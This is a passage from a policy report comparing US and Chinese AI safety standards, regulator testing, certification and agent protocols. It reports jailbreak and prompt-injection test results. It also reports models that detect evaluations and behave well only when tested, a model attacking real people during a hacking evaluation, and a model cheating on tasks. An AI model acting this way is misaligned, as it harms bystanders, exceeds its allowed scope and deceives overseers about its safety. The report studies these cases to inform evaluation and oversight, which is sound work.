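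The standard gets most of its force from the Interim Measures for generative AI, binding rules that China issued in 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures are vague about what the assessment should contain, and the standard supplies the detail. *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, from the European project SESEC, explains that companies must carry out the assessment in line with the basic requirements and give the report to the regulator. They also submit their annotation rules, keyword list and test questions.

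*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 to describe what happens after the paperwork. The company gives the regulator test accounts, and officials or their contractors try the model before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company retrains it and tries again. No one formally fails, but this can delay a launch for a long time. Some lawyers still regard the process as simple registration, and practice seems to have varied between provinces.

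Regulators have often demanded more than the published minimum. The technology company NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and aim for a refusal rate of 97 per cent, according to Bit Wise. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that put the demand at 20,000 to 70,000 questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Both accounts predate the final standard. If the larger figures are right, regulators had enough questions to assess each risk separately, though they may not have done so.

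According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the filing process by 31 October 2026, compared with 190 in August 2024. Another 955 applications that run directly on a filed model had completed a simpler local registration, which might be enough for the school chatbot. Foreign brands also file. According to a headline alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November.

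The regulator completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. Officials can hardly study every model in depth at that rate, so they probably rely heavily on companies' own reports. CSET doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow the standards closely. A company could also hide forbidden training data from the regulator.

The labelling standard is the exception because it is mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that the government approved GB 45438 together with labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies must mark AI-generated content with both visible labels and hidden information in the file. An inspector can check a label far more easily than a training set. But a labelled picture may still be defamatory, because the label only shows that AI made it.

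### NIST's advice without pass marks

American guidance addresses many of the same risks but sets almost no numerical limits. NIST's generative AI profile, the 2024 companion to its risk framework, lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Both the American and Chinese lists include privacy, copyright and harmful bias. Besides weapons, NIST adds help with cyberattacks and people's tendency to trust or grow attached to a chatbot.

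For training data, NIST suggests that companies adopt policies on collection and minimum quality, and check for bias, private information, copyright violations and dangerous knowledge. It doesn't set limits for any of these. For outputs, it recommends red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also suggests minimum thresholds for approving a release, but each company chooses its own.

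In 2025 NIST began work on "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies can develop into full standards. One covers documentation of datasets and models, and another covers testing and evaluation. If the maker of the school chatbot followed the documentation draft, the schools could learn where its data came from and how the company had processed it, but they would still have to decide whether the data was clean enough.

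It is difficult to find one pass mark that suits every product, and developers can train a model to pass a fixed test without making it safer. Under NIST's approach, a company can change its tests as soon as someone finds a new way to mislead the model.

But without a common pass mark, two suppliers could each tell a school that their chatbot had passed, even if the tests had nothing in common. The Chinese numbers are crude, but they let a regulator reject a model that scores 85 per cent without first arguing over what score is reasonable.

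### Dangerous capabilities

In the 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks. The May 2024 draft and the final standard omit the passage, so the Chinese text with the most precise tests leaves out some of the most serious risks. TC260 covers them instead in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no pass marks.

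The standard does not require a company to ask its chatbot about nerve gas. A chatbot that explained how to make it could still fail a question about terrorism or harm to health, but the company could write all 50 of its terrorism questions about propaganda.

The method is also too simple for this purpose. Bit Wise points out that the draft did not require testers to try to trick the model, and the final output test still consists of asking it questions from a bank. A model may refuse a blunt request but help someone who splits the same task into innocent-looking steps. Other measures reduce this danger in practice. Companies must monitor user inputs for attacks, a separate Chinese standard covers attacks on machine learning systems, and many Chinese chatbots end the conversation after a refusal. None of these measures shows how much the model could help someone who got past them.

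The standard also sets rules for content, so it offers little guidance on agents. If the study chatbot could manage a school's files, it might delete the exam results without writing a single unsafe sentence.

NIST's profile covers weapons and hacking better than China's standard because it names both and recommends attacking the model to see what it will produce. But the profile is voluntary, so an American company could release a chatbot without testing it for weapons knowledge. A Chinese company must submit test results before launching a public chatbot, though the tests may not cover weapons or hacking.

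Adding weapons questions to the Chinese question bank wouldn't solve the problem, because a 90 per cent pass mark makes little sense for them. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, independently each time, someone who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A useful test would have to measure the most that a skilled and persistent person could get from the model, and neither GB/T 45654 nor NIST's profile sets a limit on that.

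## Who can check that an AI developer meets a standard

Buyers abroad can rely on a test result only if they have reason to trust whoever ran the test. Suppose a hospital in Ohio wants a Chinese model to summarise patients' notes, and a bank in Chengdu wants an American model to answer customers. Both suppliers can produce evidence that their models are safe, but most of it will come from the suppliers themselves or from organisations in their own countries.

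### A chain that works for kettles

Makers of ordinary goods solved this problem long ago. When a factory in Ningbo exports an electric kettle, the evidence passes through five links:

1. A standard sets the highest temperature that the handle may reach.
2. A laboratory boils water in the kettle and measures the handle, using an agreed method.
3. A certification body examines the results, and perhaps the factory, and issues a certificate.
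4. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certification body are competent and impartial.
5. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another and agree to treat one another's work as equivalent, so a buyer abroad can accept the certificate without repeating the test.

The ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States and the China National Accreditation Service already belong to the same international arrangements for recognizing certificates and laboratories. These arrangements don't bind governments, so a regulator can still require its own test.

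For AI, an early step in this chain is missing, because nobody has agreed how much help with a cyberattack is too much, or how to measure it. An accreditation body approves a laboratory for particular test methods, so it can't approve one for a method that researchers still dispute. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute offered to help developers work out practices that might later inform formal standards. Unlike a product such as a kettle, an AI model can also change after it is tested, because its developer can alter its instructions or filters the next day.

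### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, has the most complete chain of checks. Auditors from a certification body read the company's risk assessments and other records, interview staff and check whether they follow the procedures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI to the general standard for certification bodies, including what auditors must know and how to work out how long an audit should take. Accreditation bodies can hold certification bodies to both the general standard and ISO/IEC 42006.

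Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO 42001 certificate for its AI management system from Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. A bank in Chengdu could rely on it much as it would on an American certificate for quality management. But the bank would not learn from it how often Claude gives customers bad advice, because the auditors don't have to ask the model any questions. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and a developer may release several models in that time.

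The company also pays its auditor. Accreditation limits this conflict of interest, partly by stopping a certification body from advising a company on the system it will certify, but doesn't remove the conflict.

California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

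### Registering a service in China

China's registration system lets officials question a model before launch instead of relying only on the company's own tests. Since July 2026, platforms that host personalised chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users have also had to submit a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

China's regulator can delay a launch, which gives it more power than an ISO auditor. But an Ohio hospital would learn very little from a service's registration, because the regulator publishes the names of registered services without their scores, and many of the test questions concern Chinese politics. An outside laboratory can't check the result without seeing the questions and answers.

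The process may also miss the risks that worry foreign governments most. In an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI publishes much more about how individual models behave. It recently changed its name to match the administration's term "super intelligence," but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists much the same duties as in 2025.

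Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared the company's models with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

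In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved (CAISI, 2026).

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
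| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 33 to 39 points on the first three benchmarks and by no more than 7 on the others. One possible reason is that DeepSeek had seen some of the public questions during training, but the hacking benchmark is public too, so this can't explain the whole pattern. Some of the other tests are also so easy for these models that they leave little room for a gap.

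To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rated the models' ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

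CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a gap of about two months. Both figures depend on the mix of tests, so neither is definitive. CAISI gave five fields equal weight, but two of them had only one test each, one on hacking and one on abstract puzzles, so those two tests made up about two-fifths of the total weight. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

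There are still good reasons to take CAISI's work seriously. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it confirmed that it was running the model properly by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also doesn't seem to publish only results that favour American companies. In 2025 it found the American alternative to DeepSeek 35 per cent cheaper, but it later reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

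A capability score can't show that a model meets a safety standard. A less capable model may be safer because it can do less harm, or more dangerous because it makes more mistakes.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI looked more closely at safeguards in July 2026, when it tested an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

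CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 as it worked through simulated emails, calendars and documents. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. Automated searches for new attacks found some that worked, though GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models and less long than the closed American ones.

Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published the results a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

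The first test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent but never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable American models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms had no consequences, so a real company's network would probably be harder to attack.

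Ten attempts are also too few for a precise result. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, another laboratory making ten attempts would have a 35 per cent chance of seeing no successes. It might then report that the model can't carry out the attack.

CAISI had different access to the two countries' models. It tested the American models' capabilities on versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get, and switched those safeguards back on, including separate filters, to test how well they worked. But it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. This is a fair test of what a criminal can download, but it is less useful to a hospital that plans to buy the service from Z.ai. CAISI warns that results from the online version might differ.

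### CAICT's benchmark and Concordia's monitor

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research academy, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. Companies register their models and CAICT issues certificates. In the 2026 round, it planned to test products in June and July, including coding models, development platforms, smartphones and agents.

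In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba (nine), Z.ai (four) and DeepSeek (two). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the mildest grade. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that the models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks.

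These results are unflattering to Chinese developers, so CAICT isn't simply promoting them. But ChinAI notes that CAICT made most of its reported results anonymous, so a buyer can learn that two models were high risk but not which two. The companies also choose whether to register, and CAICT helps write China's national standards, as CAISI is meant to do for American ones.

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform names the models it tests. It covers 15 developers from several countries and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each danger, Concordia scores what a model can do and how well it behaves, and gives it a risk index. Much of the testing uses public benchmarks, including ones from Stanford University and Meta.

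Concordia described its results for the third quarter of 2025 in *10 key insights*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemical risks. In one biology test, only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of harmful requests. In a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

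A Chinese organisation gave American models its best marks for safety, and CAISI reached a similar conclusion about jailbreaks in its DeepSeek evaluation. Agreement between bodies on opposite sides of the rivalry is more convincing than either finding alone, although their tests may be similar enough to miss the same problems.

Concordia's more recent findings are less reassuring. In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain some of the rise.

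A risk index isn't a probability, so a 50 per cent rise doesn't necessarily mean that an accident has become 50 per cent more likely. Concordia also uses honesty tests as an early warning of loss of control, but a model could do well on them and still resist being switched off.

Concordia's independence can also be questioned. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe it as an independent social enterprise, but they wrote the framework with three people from Z.ai. CAISI has a similar problem because it depends on voluntary agreements with the American companies whose models it tests. Evaluators need developers' cooperation, so neither arrangement is suspicious in itself, but a foreign government will notice both.

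### Politics in the choice of tests

The rivalry is most visible in CAISI's decision in 2025 to measure how often models repeated misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI examined this again when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking that November.

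The American reason for this test is that a foreign government could use a popular model to influence people. That concern is legitimate, and a false answer about history is a fault in any chatbot. But a neutral test would also check whether models repeat false claims that favour Washington. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the test's neutrality harder to believe by presenting the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI".

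CAICT observed in its November 2025 report that foreign tests concentrate on the most advanced risks and on malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) criticizes this practice, citing research which found that Chinese frameworks treat departures from the Party's account as a risk to content security.

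The two countries can therefore mark down the same company for opposite faults. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's chains of reasoning involved "sensitive categories" and called this a new type of content security risk. If those categories include politics, a developer that corrected this could do worse on CAISI's test.

Beijing usually responds to American criticism by saying that Washington politicises technology. The foreign ministry said so in February 2025, when governments were banning DeepSeek from official devices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for China's World Internet Conference with contributions from CAICT, makes the more constructive proposal that countries coordinate their tests so that others can compare and review the evidence.

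The two countries' tests have become more similar since 2025. CAISI's 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no score for political narratives, and none of Concordia's four categories covers politics. Moonshot had also made its models less useful for cyberattacks by late October, according to AI Safety in China. That change may be unrelated to CAISI's findings, but it addresses the same concern.

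### Why a pass proves so little

Even an honest laboratory with no political motive would struggle to show that an advanced model is safe, because the model may recognise the test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every time without being safe.

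Checking whether an AI developer meets a standard has become complicated. During a British hacking evaluation in July 2026, for example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour.

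Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in that case, because the model may have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

Test questions can also leak into training data, so the American company Gray Swan keeps its questions private, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But secrecy makes a result harder for a foreign laboratory to check, and it doesn't prevent models from cheating during the test, which can make them appear better at a task than they are. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks.

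Finally, the score depends on how testers prompt and equip the model. In the GLM-5.2 tests, mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. On the JavaScript test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent in early July, but UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 24 per cent in their later comparison. A change in the set-up probably caused the difference, which is small but nearly three times the standard error that CAISI had reported. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 23 per cent, the model would have failed the first time and passed the second.

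Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after it passes a test. CAISI therefore warns that its results for GLM-5.2 measure only how easy the model is to misuse through prompts.

### What mutual recognition would need

At present, the Ohio hospital and the Chengdu bank could reasonably accept each other's management certificates, though these may have limited value. Neither should accept a foreign claim that a model is safe without seeing how the testers reached it. The two countries would need to repair the earlier links in the chain before either government could accept such a claim from the other.

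Anyone checking developers in both countries would first need shared test methods. These would have to specify the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the scoring and which safeguards are on. An international network of government institutes published a list of good practices and open questions for AI evaluations in February 2026, according to NIST. China wasn't among the network's founding members, so Chinese laboratories could follow the list but had no formal part in writing it.

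Checking is harder because the two countries have unequal access to each other's models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it without permission. Chinese testers can't do this with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights secret and restrict use from China. At best they can test the public version with its safeguards on, while CAISI has access to versions of the American models without them. People in China therefore have to take more on trust about American models than Americans do about Chinese open-weight ones.

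Testers might be able to examine a closed model without taking a copy. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study private data and models without their owners handing them over. Such tools could let a foreign testing laboratory submit secret test questions and receive only scores. The laboratory would still need proof that the developer had connected it to the model on sale, not a more cautious one.

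Repeatable results would be easiest to achieve with open-weight models. CAISI and CAICT could each run GLM-5.2 on the same harmless tasks, publish every setting and compare their scores. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, they could look for the cause before trying a more sensitive test. NIST recommends in a technical report that evaluators state the statistical model behind their results, which would make it easier to tell a real difference from chance.

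Both countries would also need accredited laboratories, and few institutions are ready. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 40 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining companies' own tests with independent assessments, and requiring government testing before companies release the most advanced models. Government laboratories would give a foreign authority an official counterpart, but that authority might trust them less than private laboratories.

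An accreditation body would have to inspect a laboratory's security as well as its statistics. The British institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests after its agents acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its work. If an American model escaped from a Chinese laboratory during an approved test and attacked a company in Ohio, the two governments would have to work out who was responsible while the attack continued.

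## Whose standards other countries and developers adopt

Most governments will never test an advanced AI model or lead work on a safety standard, so they will adopt other people's practices when they buy a product, download a model, copy a law or join an organisation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical from regulatory interoperability. Technical interoperability means that systems can connect and exchange data. Regulatory interoperability means that countries' rules overlap, for example because several of them cite the same standard. A Peruvian company could connect its software to a Chinese service even if none of Peru's law was based on China's.

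### Two programmes for AI agents

The United States and China are both writing standards for AI agents. In February 2026 CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry write standards while keeping American leadership in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), and the National Science Foundation invests in the open-source work.

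Progress on identity standards for AI agents has been slow. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST asked in February how existing standards for identity and access control should apply to agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, but Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* describes the resulting demonstration project as only planned. NIST has also begun a series of articles on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, Booth (2026) presented design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

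On 8 May the Chinese internet regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. The policy divides decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. An agent that books holidays might compare hotels by itself, ask before paying, and leave the user to decide whether to send a passport number. In sensitive industries, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and recalls. Makers of agents for office work or entertainment will mostly assess themselves.

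SAC released GB/Z 185, the national standards on connecting AI agents, on 26 June. The series consists of seven guidance documents, though an earlier Chinese report counted eight. Forkast calculates that China took only 80 days to go from the May policy to a plan for promoting its approach abroad. That figure understates how long the work took, because CESI and its partners had launched their protocol initiative in July 2025.

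The official case for the series is partly commercial. Chinese state television predicted that standard components would cut development costs and help companies launch products sooner (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*).

### From registration to a finished task

Suppose a travel company in Lima has an agent that needs to book a hotel in Chengdu, and the hotel has its own booking agent. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026) outlines how the Chinese standards would connect the two agents.

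*Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. It is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's basic protocols. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it was due to lapse in August. The draft has almost the same five parts as the ministry's outline and the same three ways for agents to interact, so the two probably share an origin.

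In the draft, a booking would go roughly like this:

1. The hotel's agent applies to a registration service, which gives it a unique identity code and credentials such as a digital certificate.
2. The agent submits a description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another service reviews the description and publishes it.
3. The Lima agent asks a discovery service for hotels in Chengdu that can take a group of 12, and gets back a ranked list.
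4. The two agents check each other's credentials.
5. The Lima agent leads the task and the hotel's agent carries out its part. They exchange messages directly, or through a shared queue if several agents are involved.
6. The hotel's agent calls the room-booking system and passes on the result.

The main safety choice comes at the first step. The ministry's outline requires agents to pass verification before they receive a code and to authenticate each other before they interact. If the hotel's agent starts taking deposits for rooms that don't exist, the registration service can revoke its credentials, and other agents will refuse to deal with it. A court could also trace the company behind it. But the power to revoke credentials would also let a registration service exclude an agent for political reasons or to protect a competitor.

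An identity code shows who is responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent behaves well. A fraudster who hijacks the hotel's agent also gets its valid credentials, and an agent that has escaped from a test won't present its code to the computers it breaks into. Identity codes are therefore more useful for assigning blame after ordinary commercial failures than for preventing loss of control.

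The later steps also involve choices. Whoever runs the discovery service decides which hotels appear first, and could favour agents with good safety records or those that pay. Direct messages keep the Lima agent's dealings with each hotel separate, while a shared queue can show the same message to several agents. Liu and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the tool access it needs, but they leave most security questions to other documents and call for logs only where someone requires monitoring.

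### The protocols that American companies already use

Developers were connecting agents long before June. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google developed the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find one another and share tasks, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

Under MCP, an airline's server might offer tools for searching flights, booking a seat and cancelling. The Lima agent's software requests the list of tools and passes it to the model. The model picks a tool, the server runs it, and the result goes back to the model for its next decision. *Agent Protocol Comparison MCP A2A and ANP* describes the server as passive, with decisions left to the model. This arrangement is simple and flexible, but the outcome depends heavily on how well the model chooses and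 on what the company using it allows.

| | What it connects | Who developed it | Reported use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agents to tools and data | Anthropic | More than 110 million downloads a month |
| A2A | Agents to one another | Google | More than 150 supporting organisations |
| GB/Z 185 | Both, with identity codes and discovery | CESI and more than 70 companies | More than 2,000 identity codes |

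The figures for MCP and A2A come from *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), which centers on a company's own agent platform. The number of codes comes from a July report by Chinese state television, carried by 每日经济新闻. The three measures aren't comparable, since one developer's automatic systems may download the same software thousands of times. Even so, the American protocols clearly had a large head start.

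The industry ministry thinks MCP and A2A don't fully meet the industry's needs and haven't produced a consensus. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls them fragmented and suited only to particular situations. These criticisms have some merit, because MCP deals with what an agent can do, not with how agents should treat one another, as *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) explains.

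It may be sensible for each protocol to cover only one job. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) presents the existing protocols as complementary layers: MCP connects agents to tools, A2A connects them to other agents, and further projects handle discovery and secure messaging. The Chinese series combines all of these functions in one package, with identity as the foundation. That gives regulators a clearer point of control, but a developer who already uses MCP has little technical reason to switch.

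Chinese companies haven't waited for the domestic standard either. Baidu has supported MCP, according to *Chinese tech companies race to expand AI services using new open-standard protocol*, and the industry ministry has proposed a sector standard on using MCP safely. Huawei, which helped draft the Chinese series, and Lenovo have joined the Linux Foundation's association for agent standards. Geopolitechs reports that the association welcomes Chinese members and plans to work with the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium. So far, companies seem more interested in making their products work with both sides' standards than in choosing between them.

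### Whether the two can work together

The Lima agent and the hotel's agent can probably communicate, technically, through a gateway that translates between them. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) proposes that gateways convert each message into a common intermediate form, then rebuild it in the other protocol. With N protocols, direct translation needs N(N − 1) ÷ 2 two-way translators, while the common form needs only N. Six protocols would need six translators instead of 15, but two would need two instead of one, so the method becomes worthwhile only if the number of protocols keeps growing.

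A draft posted with the IETF (2026) in February combines the approaches. In its diagram, a gateway handles discovery, routing and trust, while agents use A2A to communicate with each other and MCP to reach outside resources. A Chinese-style registry could in principle serve agents that use American protocols.

Translation is harder when a message includes a permission. Suppose the Lima company lets its agent spend up to $500 without asking. If the hotel's protocol can't express that limit, the gateway can refuse the booking or drop the limit, but dropping it would be dangerous. *Agentic Communication Networks* calls for gateways to preserve an agent's authority and the context of its task. It also warns that models interpret messages and call tools too slowly for strict real-time control. A hotel booking can wait a few seconds, but an order to stop a factory robot should travel by a separate,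 predictable route.

A real split is most likely over agent identity. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), SAC plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after pilot projects, and all agents operating in China may soon need a Chinese code. It isn't clear whether this would apply to an agent in Lima that only sends a request to Chengdu. If it did, a foreign company would have to register in China or deal through someone who had. Compatibility would then depend on whether Chinese registrars accepted foreign credentials, a problem that a gateway can't solve.

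China may also try to make its agent protocols international standards. SESEC thinks China is highly likely to propose them to ISO, IEC or the ITU once they have matured at home. The ITU already lists several agent standards from 2025, including one on collaboration between agents. If an international body adopted Chinese-style identity codes, countries that required them could cite WTO rules in answer to complaints about trade barriers, at least for products. The American initiative also aims for leadership in international bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a July meeting thought the two countries might split on agent standards.

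### How Europe writes its standards

The European Union can more directly change what foreign developers do. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a high-risk system into service in the EU, wherever the company is based. High-risk uses include screening job applicants. The Act sets the requirements such a system must meet and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards.

The European Commission first sends a formal request to the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts, and the national standards bodies vote on them. The Commission then assesses each text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law only after this citation. A company may still use another method, but it must show that the method meets the law.

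JTC 21 had a good reason to reuse ISO and IEC texts. Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* that international agreements give the two organisations priority in developing harmonised standards. But the best-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, lets each company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, while the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system and protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

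Fundamental rights also make European standard-setting unusually political. Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission took an active part in working group discussions, especially on rights, and that the EU regarded this as exceptional. Much of their evidence comes from unrecorded conversations, so outsiders can't easily check it. If they are right, Chinese officials have some basis for comparing their own state guidance with Europe's. Hennessy and Mügge warn that the Commission's interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards.

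The standards are also late. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the July meeting counted the approval of JTC 21's first standard among the summer's successes. That standard is a small part of what companies will need, and its approval by a standards body does not mean the Commission has cited it.

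This timetable casts doubt on the Chinese official Sun Wei's claim that the EU already relies on a China-led data quality standard to assess compliance, because European authorities can't be using it to enforce high-risk rules that don't apply yet. Sun may have meant that European drafters are using the text. That would still be a success for China, but a citation in the Official Journal would be much better evidence.

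### Whether European law moves developers more

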